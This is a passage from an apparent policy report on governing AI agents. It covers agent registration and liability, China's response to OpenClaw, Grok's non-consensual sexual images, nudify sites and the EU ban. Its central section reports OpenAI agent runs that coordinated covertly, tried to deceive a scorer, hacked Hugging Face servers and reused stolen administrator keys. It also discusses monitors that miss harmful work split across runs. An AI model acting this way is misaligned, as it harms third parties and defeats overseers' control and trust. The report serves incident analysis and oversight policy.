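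Keeping ownership records confidential would partly answer the objection about privacy. People have good reasons to keep a personal agent's activities private, for instance when it asks about an illness or helps them report an employer's wrongdoing. A record that tied all its actions to a legal name would be a powerful tool for surveillance, and attackers would want it. Moltbook kept a small register of this kind, and Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access the email addresses of the agents' owners. Collecting less information would also help, because an agent that only sorts its owner's files does not need a public identity.

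The burden depends on what people have to register. Agents are easy to create and often short-lived, so requiring a separate application for each would be impractical on a site with 1.5 million of them. Registering each owner once and giving that owner's agents linked identifiers would be much less work. Small sites run by volunteers would still struggle to check the identifiers, and matplotlib's maintainers already had too much to do.

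Evasion is the hardest problem. Moltbook had trouble stopping humans from posing as agents, while on other sites an agent can pose as a human and avoid registration. MJ Rathbun was open about being an AI, but if openness leads to paperwork and rejected code, the next owner may tell their agent not to disclose it. A criminal could also use someone else's identity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* notes that anyone holding one of the exposed login tokens could have acted as the agent it belonged to. A register with poor security could therefore direct blame at an innocent owner.

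Registration would therefore help most in settling ordinary disputes with owners who mean no great harm, such as MJ Rathbun's owner, if their account is true. It would do little against a fraudster who runs a local model under a stolen name. The police would have to trace him through payments and internet records, as they would if he had written the letters himself.

### Making the owner pay

Hadfield leaves open who should be liable for whatever an agent does. Legislatures could choose its owner or the developer of the underlying model. She thinks the law may eventually let agents sue and be sued in their own names, as companies can. They would then need assets or insurance to meet claims.

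Leicht doubts that liability can do this much. The more an agent decides for itself, the harder it is to treat its actions as its owner's, especially when the instructions are vague or one agent serves many people. He draws on Dean Ball's objection to strict liability, under which a person pays for harm even after taking reasonable care. Ball argues that because nobody can predict in detail what an agent will do, such a rule could discourage people from using agents at all without making the agents safer.

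This is a fair objection to making every owner pay for every accident, but it is much less persuasive against making careless owners pay. MJ Rathbun's owner could have seen that an unsupervised program with a blog, strong opinions and orders not to ask questions might publish something harmful, even without predicting an article about Shambaugh. Reading posts before they went online would have taken a few minutes a day, and the owner could easily have turned the agent off after the attack.

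A careful owner is a harder case. Someone who installs OpenClaw, keeps the default settings and gives it a harmless task has less reason to expect trouble, so some of the responsibility seems to belong to whoever chose the defaults. But OpenClaw is free, so the project earns nothing per copy to pay claims with, and its licence lets anyone alter it. European law already puts some duties on those who deploy AI systems. Liability of any kind also applies only after the harm is done, so it suits damage that money can repair, and no owner could pay for a catastrophe.

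### China's warnings and subsidies

China acted quickly because OpenClaw had spread quickly there. Retired people and housewives queued at events where technology companies installed it for them. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that in March 2026 the central government warned state enterprises and agencies not to put it on office computers. The national vulnerability database published guidance telling everybody else to install only the latest official version, give the agent as few permissions as possible, keep its activity logs on, and avoid unofficial copies and add-ons that ask for passwords. A state research academy planned to start testing agents against trustworthiness standards later that month.

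These measures targeted the people who run agents and their employers, which makes sense for software that anyone can copy. A ministry can order a state bank to remove OpenClaw and check that it has, but it can only advise a retired person at home. The government has more influence over the many people who use versions from Tencent, Alibaba or Baidu, because it can regulate those companies, and they can change their products' settings.

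The government also wanted people to use agents. The Wire China reports that it aims to have more than 70% of enterprises in sectors such as health care and manufacturing using them by 2027. In the same month as the warnings, a district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan, about $289,000, for OpenClaw applications. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China said that Chinese regulators usually respond to new technologies extraordinarily quickly, but that people were taking up OpenClaw even faster.

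## Separate runs that acted together: the OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

The agents on Moltbook mostly ignored one another, even though the forum was made for them. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Over five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, the model repository, although nobody at OpenAI had asked them to.

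People who say there is no single AI to govern usually assume that separate runs behave independently. These runs had separate tasks and memories, and OpenAI had tried to isolate them, so they are a good test of that assumption.

### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to attack one program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of those are probably impossible.

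On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help through an internal service that supplied software to all the agents. Others replied, and three hours later 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag by cheating, so they spent the next few days trying to deceive it. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting their flags.

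On 9 July a second agent, with the same task and a larger computing budget, took over the first one's notes and began assigning work to other agents. Two days later an agent found a way into Hugging Face, where the group hoped to learn how the scorer worked. Hundreds of agents then switched to the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and nobody has publicly explained why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

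### What each investigator could see

Hugging Face could see only what reached its own systems, so hundreds of runs looked like one intruder. An account of the company's findings by Fortune (2026) refers to "the agent" in the singular and describes it as fairly cautious and not trying to break anything.

OpenAI could see far more. It had records of its training runs and internal networks going back to May, and it reviewed millions of runs for similar behaviour. It also had the most to lose from what it found, so it invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three researchers learned in six days at OpenAI's offices.

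They had nearly all the messages and eventually about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote while working. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts. When they traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, most of those agents' transcripts were missing. OpenAI later supplied a set covering over 90% of the activity.

The investigation had other limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could redact the investigators' report, and they could not experiment on the model responsible for most of the attack because OpenAI had locked it away.

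The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. Commenters on LessWrong, where the findings appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected to all of this. One wanted outsiders to have the same access as US transport accident investigators, by law if necessary.

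That is a reasonable demand, but the main numbers are probably sound because anyone with the data could recount the messages. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on a model's judgement of what counted as taking part. Claims about the agents' motives and how well they worked together are even less certain.

### Weights, circumstances and communication

Separate runs can act together because they have the same weights, are in the same situation, or communicate. The cause matters because retraining the model addresses shared weights, changing its tasks or surroundings addresses a shared situation, and closing the channel between runs addresses communication.

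About 95% of the agents involved were runs of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for most or all of the rest. The runs often came up with the same idea independently. For example, two invented personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other, apparently without copying. The runs also understood messages so terse that a human would struggle to read them. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models doing the same or similar work.

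OpenAI found that the internal model had picked up some of these habits in training, where it had learned to pass data through improvised channels and had sometimes been rewarded for it. OpenAI had already wiped one message board on 6 July, after agents broke into and overloaded the software service. It restarted the tests the next day, and new runs were communicating again within 24 hours. These runs could not remember the earlier board, so the tendency must have come from their weights, their surroundings or both.

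But having the same weights was not enough to make a run use the board. If OpenAI started 20,000 runs, the 1,200 that used it were only 6% of them. The 95% figure also does not show that the internal model was more likely to join than Sol, because Wijk and colleagues do not say how many runs of each model OpenAI started.

The 198 tasks that no model had solved were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with hard tasks also tended to work for longer, which gave them more time to find the board, so the figure reflects both difficulty and working time.

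After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models broke into systems outside their task. It found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the models had the same instructions and surrounding software as the versions its customers use. This result is preliminary and comes from the company that sells those versions, but so large a drop suggests that much of the behaviour depended on the models' instructions and software.

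The timing is the best evidence that communication played a part. On the morning of 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were working against Hugging Face. Then one agent confirmed that it could read files there, another reproduced the result and posted it, and within hours the share was above 90%. The agents' weights and tasks had not changed since the day before. Some agents also used their peers' participation as an excuse. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it".

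The messages mostly spread a discovery that the agents already had reason to want. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as following an assignment, and 21 as wanting to help the others. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

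Shared weights and circumstances therefore probably gave many runs the same aim, and communication probably let them pursue it together. The reports do not support a more exact conclusion, because nobody varied one cause while holding the others fixed. OpenAI could separate the causes by running the same model on the same tasks without letting the runs communicate, and then on solvable tasks with communication allowed. Outsiders would need access to the model to run these tests.

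### The 500 that did not join

About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board did not take part in the attack. This does not show that they refused, or that copies of a model can be relied on to disagree about something this serious.

The figures suggest otherwise. Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that were active around the time of the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. More than 90% of them joined, so at most 53 did not. Around 450 of the non-joiners must therefore have been outside this group. Many of those had probably finished before the attack began or arrived when it was nearly over, although the investigators do not give a breakdown.

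They quote only one agent that declined outright, after recognising the activity as malicious. Another kept taking part in the attack but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third, which had found the first way into Hugging Face, vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data, and the agent that had proposed the plan obeyed.

Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was going on, but none did. This is discouraging for any company that hopes one copy of a model will report the others. The tens of thousands of runs that never found the board are not much reassurance either, because nobody knows what most of them would have done if they had found it.

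### Why correlation matters more than the average

Suppose a company starts *n* runs, each of which fails with probability *p*. A failure here might mean joining an attack. If every pair of runs has correlation ρ, then

expected failures = *np*

variance = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is the square root of the variance. If 1,000 runs each fail with probability 0.01, the company should expect ten failures whatever the correlation is. If the runs are independent (ρ = 0), the variance is 9.9 and the standard deviation is about 3, so nearly every batch will have fewer than 20 failures.

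If ρ is 0.1, a fairly weak correlation, the variance is about 101 times as large and the standard deviation is about 32. Because a batch can't have fewer than zero failures, a spread that wide around an average of ten means that most batches have few failures and some have a great many. For example, one batch in 11 might contain a shared trigger, such as a posted discovery, that makes each run fail with probability 0.109. That batch would have about 109 failures and the other ten would have none. The average would still be about ten, and the correlation would be about 0.1.

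This makes testing much less informative. If the runs are independent and the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs is about 1 in 23,000, so a clean result is strong evidence that the rate is lower. In the example with a shared trigger, the company would see a clean result 10 times out of 11, and could then release a model that later fails a hundred times in one afternoon.

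The high turnout against Hugging Face does not prove correlation by itself. If 533 agents had each decided separately, with a 90% chance of joining, about 480 would still have joined. But independent decisions would not explain the sudden rise from 20% to over 90% after one agent's discovery.

### Many services, one model

Runs can have correlated failures without communicating. GPT-4o flattered people all over the world in the same week of April 2025, although its conversations had no contact with each other. If 50 hospitals use one model to summarise patients' notes and it tends to leave out a certain drug allergy, all 50 will have the same gap in their records, so moving between them will not make a patient safer.

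Economists and computer scientists call this monoculture, by analogy with a region that grows a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own judgement or with a shared algorithm. They show that hiring can be worse overall when both firms use the algorithm, even if it is more accurate than either firm's own judgement and neither has a reason to stop using it. This is because an applicant whom the algorithm misjudges no longer gets an independent second look.

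*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examined the related question of whether the same individuals get bad results from every system. It found that systems with shared training data reliably failed the same people more often than independent systems would. Sharing a general-purpose model had mixed effects that depended heavily on how developers adapted it to each task. The correlation therefore depends on more than the weights, and two hospitals that set up the same model differently may see it fail on different patients.

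Using several models may not solve this problem, because different models are not necessarily independent. The internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol both joined the attack on Hugging Face, and both came from OpenAI, which trains its models to work with other agents. Using several models also has a drawback, because a single fix, like the one made to GPT-4o, no longer reaches everyone.

### Is the agent the run, the model or the group?

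There is a good case for counting each run as a separate individual. Each of OpenAI's agents had its own task, budget and memory, and most used consistent names on the board. They disagreed, and sometimes overwrote each other's work and complained about it. One proposed a risky experiment that would help the others, then decided against it because it might fail its own task. Another lost part of its memory to a technical fault, then noticed messages under its own name that it could not remember writing. This fits Beckmann and Butlin's view that links within a single conversation matter most. Their view would count about 1,200 individuals on the board.

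The model accounts for what the runs had in common. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident primarily to the internal research model, and the company responded by locking up that model's weights. But the model is a poor fit as the unit, because it includes the thousands of runs that never found the board and leaves out the runs of Sol that attacked Hugging Face.

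Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the OpenAI agents as an organisation with a sprawling hierarchy and a boss who took over from the founder. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond and colleagues warn of "emergent agency", in which a group of agents has abilities or goals that its members lack.

As a group, the OpenAI agents could do things that a single run could not. For instance, a run ends when it submits its answer, so it can't see what happens next, but in a group one agent can submit while the others watch. Some agents near the end of their budgets agreed to ruin their own chances in such experiments, under pressure from other agents that Wijk and colleagues call recruiters.

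It is less clear that the group had a goal of its own. Its members were trying to pass a test, and the group worked to help them do so. Its structure was also fragile, since activity dropped sharply once the main coordinators stopped on 12 July. The investigators worry that Sol exaggerated how well the agents worked together. But one investigator had expected to find either a single initial agent or a planned multi-agent test, and instead reported in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that 1,200 completely separate agents had formed large teams.

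A regulator does not have to decide which of these is the real agent. A rule that assessed harm run by run would miss a thousand small contributions to one attack. But to find out which run first got into Hugging Face, an investigator has to read the transcripts of individual runs. To prevent a repeat, a developer has to change the weights, the tasks or the channel, none of which belongs to any single run.

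The choice has practical consequences for monitoring. In this incident, many individual transcripts revealed that the agents were coordinating, because the agents wrote quite openly about cheating and breaking rules. One LessWrong commenter had feared that no single transcript would reveal this. OpenAI says the review system it offers customers, in which a second model checks risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Future agents may divide a harmful job into pieces that each look innocent. A monitor would then have to compare runs, which only someone with access to all of them can do.

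### One company could stop them, but did so late

OpenAI had that access. On 20 July it stopped the ExploitGym runs, shut down the places where the agents had been leaving messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. It told the public the next day (OpenAI, 2026). By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the internal model and models derived from it. Four days later it found and shut down one more version from the same family. It needed neither a court order nor anything like the AI Kill Switch Act to do this. It then reconstructed the attack from its own records.

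OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, and an internal team noticed around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a message board and an ExploitGym test, but they decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of the software service, but incident-response leaders did not understand that the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

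OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until a week after Hugging Face had ended it. During that week, agents also broke further into OpenAI's own systems. Stopping a run does not remove what it has left behind, and on 19 July runs of a different internal model found security keys from earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access.

Running the agents centrally also helped cause the problem. OpenAI supplied the unsolvable tasks, the shared service and the computing power, and started tens of thousands of runs at about the same time. A thousand people running their own agents at home would be unlikely to reproduce those conditions by accident. If they did, Hugging Face could still block the agents, but each owner would have to stop their own agents, and nobody could collect all the transcripts to find out what had happened.

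OpenAI expects attackers to build groups of agents like this one on purpose. With one copy of an open-weight model and enough rented hardware, a person could start hundreds of runs, give them a way to communicate and tell them what to attack.

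## The same harm from a hosted service and from free tools: sexual images made without consent

Fable 5 and Kimi K3 differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of who controls the weights. Sexual images made without consent allow a closer comparison. In January 2026, Grok, a hosted chatbot that one company controls, produced large numbers of them. Others come from scores of "nudify" websites, some of which appear to use open-weight models, and from programs that people run on their own computers.

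Most of this harm is cumulative. Each image injures a particular person, so preventing most of the images would spare most of the victims.

### Grok in January 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns the social network X, where Grok has a public account. On 29 December 2025 X introduced a feature that let users alter real photographs, including by undressing the people in them, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Grok's account posted the results where anyone could see them, including the people in the photographs.

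Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok's account in the nine days to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

To estimate how many were sexual, the reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to identify women and one to judge sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period and classed 65% as sexualised, which implies about 3 million. CCDH included men and children and counted anyone in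 underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so the two estimates don't contradict each other.

CCDH also estimated that Grok had made 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days. The Decoder reported that CCDH found 101 in its sample, about 0.5%, and applied that share to a total of 4.6 million images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about people's ages could widen it. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) is therefore wrong to treat 23,000 as a minimum, though even 19,000 would be appalling.

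A bigger weakness is that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or prompts, or determine whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so some of the 3 million images may show adults who altered pictures of themselves, as Musk did. Other counts suggest a problem of about this size. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 Grok images. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over one day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

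### What X changed

On 8 January, ten days after the feature's launch, X limited image creation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. About 16 days after the launch, it said that nobody would be able to use Grok's account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. At CCDH's average rate, each day of delay during the peak added about 270,000 sexualised images.

OpenAI began fixing its flattering version of GPT-4o within three days of launching it, and X had the same kind of control over Grok. But X was benefiting from the attention. On 6 January its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and argues that the company removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed and edginess. This doesn't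 prove that X delayed deliberately, but it does mean that central control protects people only when the company wants to use it or somebody makes it do so.

Conger and colleagues reported that, after the second change, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The change also did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, and deleting a post did not delete the image itself. These findings date from January, so they are weak evidence of how Grok behaves now.

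### Eleven months of investigation

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 26 January the European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) quotes the Commission's statement that it would examine whether X had submitted a risk report on Grok's functions before deploying them. El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said limiting the images was not enough and that X had to eliminate them.

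In the United States, Grok kept running with little government intervention, as Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January.

The European case was still open on 3 December. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so the reports should have covered it. Requiring platforms to assess their risks achieves very little if they can leave out their own chatbots.

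Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and in serious cases it can ask a court to make payment firms, advertisers or internet providers cut a service off. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by 14 October Ofcom had not issued even provisional findings. It had narrowed the case to illegal content after discovering that accounts without age checks could sometimes see pornography X was supposed to hide from them. X fixed the problem as soon as Ofcom raised it.

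A regulator dealing with one company can thus get a problem fixed by asking, long before it can prove a breach. X first limited Grok three days after Ofcom contacted it, but X also faced pressure from several governments and public anger, so the change can't be credited to Ofcom alone. Formal rulings still matter because a company that can launch a feature like this, gain traffic from it and withdraw it two weeks later without a penalty has little reason to test the next one.

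British law has a gap in the same place as X's own fix. In February Ofcom described limits on how the Online Safety Act applies to AI chatbots. The duties in the X case are for services where users encounter each other's content, so they apply poorly to a chatbot that answers one person in private.

### The nudify websites and their suppliers

*Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and online abuse, identified 181 websites that turn an uploaded photo of a real person into a sexual image or video. Together they had more than 40 million unique visitors a month, and the largest had 9 million.

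Such a website is also a hosted service for the person uploading the photograph. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) reports that at least two of the ten most-visited sites send photographs to a model they label as Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. If the label is right and the operators have their own copies, Alibaba has no more power over the operators than Moonshot has over someone who downloaded Kimi K3.

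The operators depend on other companies. Mantzarlis and the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation examined the ten sites, and Grüne (2026), an Austrian Green party press release, gives more of the results. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* covers an earlier sample of 85 sites.

| What the site needs | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Hosting or delivery of its pages | Cloudflare for all ten; Amazon or Cloudflare for 62 of the 85 |
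| Sign-in | Google for eight of the ten and 53 of the 85 |
| Payment | Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Apple Pay or Revolut for at least five of the ten |
| Advertising | Meta, for the platform behind at least one of the ten |

El Español's *Las webs que desnudan con IA ya tienen 40 millones de visitas* (2026) reports that about a quarter of traffic to the 181 sites in ISD's study came from Google or Bing searches and more than half came directly. Removing the sites from search results would make them harder for newcomers to find, but most visits don't come through search.

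The many websites in this trade depend on relatively few suppliers. Cloudflare alone could disrupt all ten of the largest sites in a day. The sites could move to a less scrupulous provider, but that would cost money and might make them slower or less reliable. A company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic has good reasons not to judge what its customers publish, but those reasons are weaker when a law has already banned the product.

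Pressure on the app stores seems to have had some effect. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, found no apps specifically for making nude images in Apple's or Google's stores and concluded that the stores had apparently succeeded in banning them. But it easily found websites for making such images through a search engine. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* still describes operators who use mainstream platforms to reach customers and collect payment. A store can remove an app that advertises this purpose, but will have more trouble policing a general photo editor that can do the same thing.

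### Who each law targets

| Target | Examples | What someone has to discover first |
|---|---|---|
| People who publish the images | US Take It Down Act | The image and who posted it |
| Platforms that carry them | Take It Down Act; UK Online Safety Act; EU Digital Services Act | The image, or a failure in the platform's precautions |
| People who make them | UK offence of creating an intimate image without consent | The image or the device, even if nobody published it |
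| Suppliers of tools | EU ban; British legislation on nudification tools | The tool and who runs it |

The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including realistic fakes. It also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it. The removal duty began only in May 2026, so people depicted in Grok's images that January could not use it. Even now, victims must find an image before they can request its removal, and Grok, the platform's own software, was producing images faster than anyone could report them.

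Since February 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to create such an image of an adult, or to ask someone else to, even if nobody shares it. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the UK government introduced in 2025, contained a separate offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce child abuse images. Digital Watch, a news service on digital policy, reports that the government is also legislating against nudification tools and wants internet providers to block sites that refuse to comply.

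The EU's ban, an amendment to its AI Act, took effect on 2 December 2026. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, it covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The ban applies to companies that sell a system for making such material, companies that sell any system without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, and deployers who use a system to make it. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

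Under that wording, the ban may not cover many of the pictures that caused the scandal. A woman in a bikini is not obviously showing her intimate parts, and CCDH's 3 million images included pictures of people in swimwear. The ban is also unlikely to reach someone who makes an image at home, because the AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

It is harder to predict what "reasonable safety measures" will mean for an open-weight model. A developer might train its model to refuse such requests, knowing that users can undo the training. If that counts as reasonable, nudify sites can keep building on the model, and if it doesn't, the ban could affect developers who never intended to supply those sites. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines were still a draft,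 open for comment until 8 January 2027.

### The first day of the European ban

On the morning of 2 December, nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The only one that appeared to be down was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One case is weak evidence, but an operator subject to an EU country's law is at greater risk from the ban than one elsewhere.

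The sites' main concession to the law was a box that users ticked to confirm they had consent. To avoid harming anyone, Mantzarlis and a colleague tested the sites with a realistic picture of a person who does not exist. No site rejected the picture because of its content, and most began processing it without payment. But because no real person's consent was involved, the test could not show whether the sites would reject a photograph of a real classmate uploaded without consent. Mantzarlis argues that regulators need either full access to how the sites process photographs or legal permission to test them with real images that people have donated. A ban that depends on consent is difficult to enforce without one of these.

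Many of the authorities were barely ready. Krone's *KI-Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Austria and two other member states had not set up the national AI authority that EU law has required since August 2025. Ireland's was five months old. The Commission did ask Google, Apple and Meta that day how they were preventing the spread of nudification apps. Those companies can make the sites harder to find, but The Brussels Times lists no requests to Cloudflare or the card companies.

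One day is too short to judge a ban, and operators that ignored it at first may reconsider after the first large fine. But even blocking the ten sites throughout the EU would have left about five-sixths of their traffic unaffected, since only about 6.3 million of their 38 million visits in October came from there. By contrast, X's second change applied to requests from anywhere.

### Did the images move elsewhere?

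Grok posted far fewer images on X after 8 January. Some of the people who had been making them could have switched to its app or to the nudify websites, so the total number of images may have fallen by less. xAI has not published the records that would show how many people switched to the app. ISD's traffic figures for the websites cover December 2025 to March 2026, but El Español reports them only as an average, which would hide a rise in mid-January.

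Most casual users probably did not switch to the websites. Those sites were already easy to find in December, yet Grok's output rose fourteenfold when image editing was free, built into an app people already had open, and promoted by its owner. People who joined in because it was easy, or because it seemed like a joke, are unlikely to seek out a dubious website and give it their card details.

More committed users do seem to come back. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* found that people quickly uploaded new versions of tools after their removal, often using the old name to attract users. In Italy, the research group AI Forensics followed four communities with more than 22,000 active accounts that shared intimate images without consent. Sky TG24's *Chiusi per abusi e violenze, i gruppi Telegram riaprono in due giorni* (2026) reports that the groups reopened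 within days of being shut down. These groups shared images rather than providing AI tools, but their members had an established habit and a community, and regular users of a nudify service may have both too.

The effect of Mr. Deepfakes closing in 2025 is less clear. It had been one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people. In October 2025, one of the best-known nudify sites had 1.98 million visits, more than double its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. Some of the forum's members may have gone there, but the site probably attracted a different and much larger group, because it let people with no skill make images from a single photograph, while the forum was mainly for publishing videos.

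Traffic to the websites has kept growing. Indicator recorded more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, and Mantzarlis recorded more than 38 million visits to the ten most-visited sites a year later. The two lists may not contain the same sites, so the growth could be smaller than these figures suggest. Better models, the addition of video and publicity from the Grok scandal could all have contributed, and nobody has separated their effect from that of displacement.

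Visits are also a poor measure of harm. Conger and colleagues compared Grok's output with Mr. Deepfakes, which held 43,000 videos at its peak, and quoted experts who thought Grok's scale was unique. That was true only of images in public view, because forums hold only what their members publish and nudify sites deliver each result to a single customer. If one in 20 of the 40 million monthly visitors to nudify sites made a single image, the sites would produce 2 million images a month, and outsiders would see only those that customers shared.

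The figures are even less informative about people who run an image model on their own computers, because these people create no web traffic, need no account and pay nobody. Police may find the images on a seized computer, and a victim may come across one that somebody has shared, but an image that its maker keeps private is unlikely to lead to a complaint. If the European ban succeeds and visits to the websites fall, some customers will have given up and others will have learned to make the images at home, but the traffic figures won't show how many did each.

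## What drug prohibition shows and does not show

Critics of AI bans expect most users to behave like the customer who loses access to a nudify website and installs an image model at home. They usually cite drug prohibition. People still wanted drugs after governments banned them, so hidden laboratories and smuggling gangs took over the supply. Critics argue that drugs grew stronger because concentrated drugs are easier to hide, and that the law mainly restrained people who would have caused no trouble anyway. They conclude that a ban on capable AI models would likewise take the models away from hospitals and universities but leave criminals with them.

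People who make the drug comparison more carefully accept that a government could regulate the largest AI developers, as it regulates pharmaceutical companies, but they expect regulation to fail against small groups that quietly build on models already in circulation. Others predict the same failure without mentioning drugs. In 2026, when American officials were threatening to restrict Chinese models, the newsletter writer ashrust said in *Open Source and Regulation Are Both Dangerous* that banning code "almost never works" and that trying would lead to partial enforcement.

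Drug bans have a mixed record, but a better one than this argument assumes. AI resembles drugs much more closely when people copy a published model than when a company trains a new one.

### Closing two suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients

In the early 1990s many American methamphetamine producers made the drug from ephedrine, a legal ingredient of cold remedies. A new federal law required distributors of ephedrine products to keep sales records and let the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the ingredients used to make the drug.

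Governments usually tighten drug enforcement gradually, and often because drug use is rising, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. The 1995 closure was large and sudden, and its cause was known. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) therefore used it to measure the effects of a cut in supply. The study compared Californian records from before and after the closure, and looked at other drugs to see whether something else had changed at the same time.

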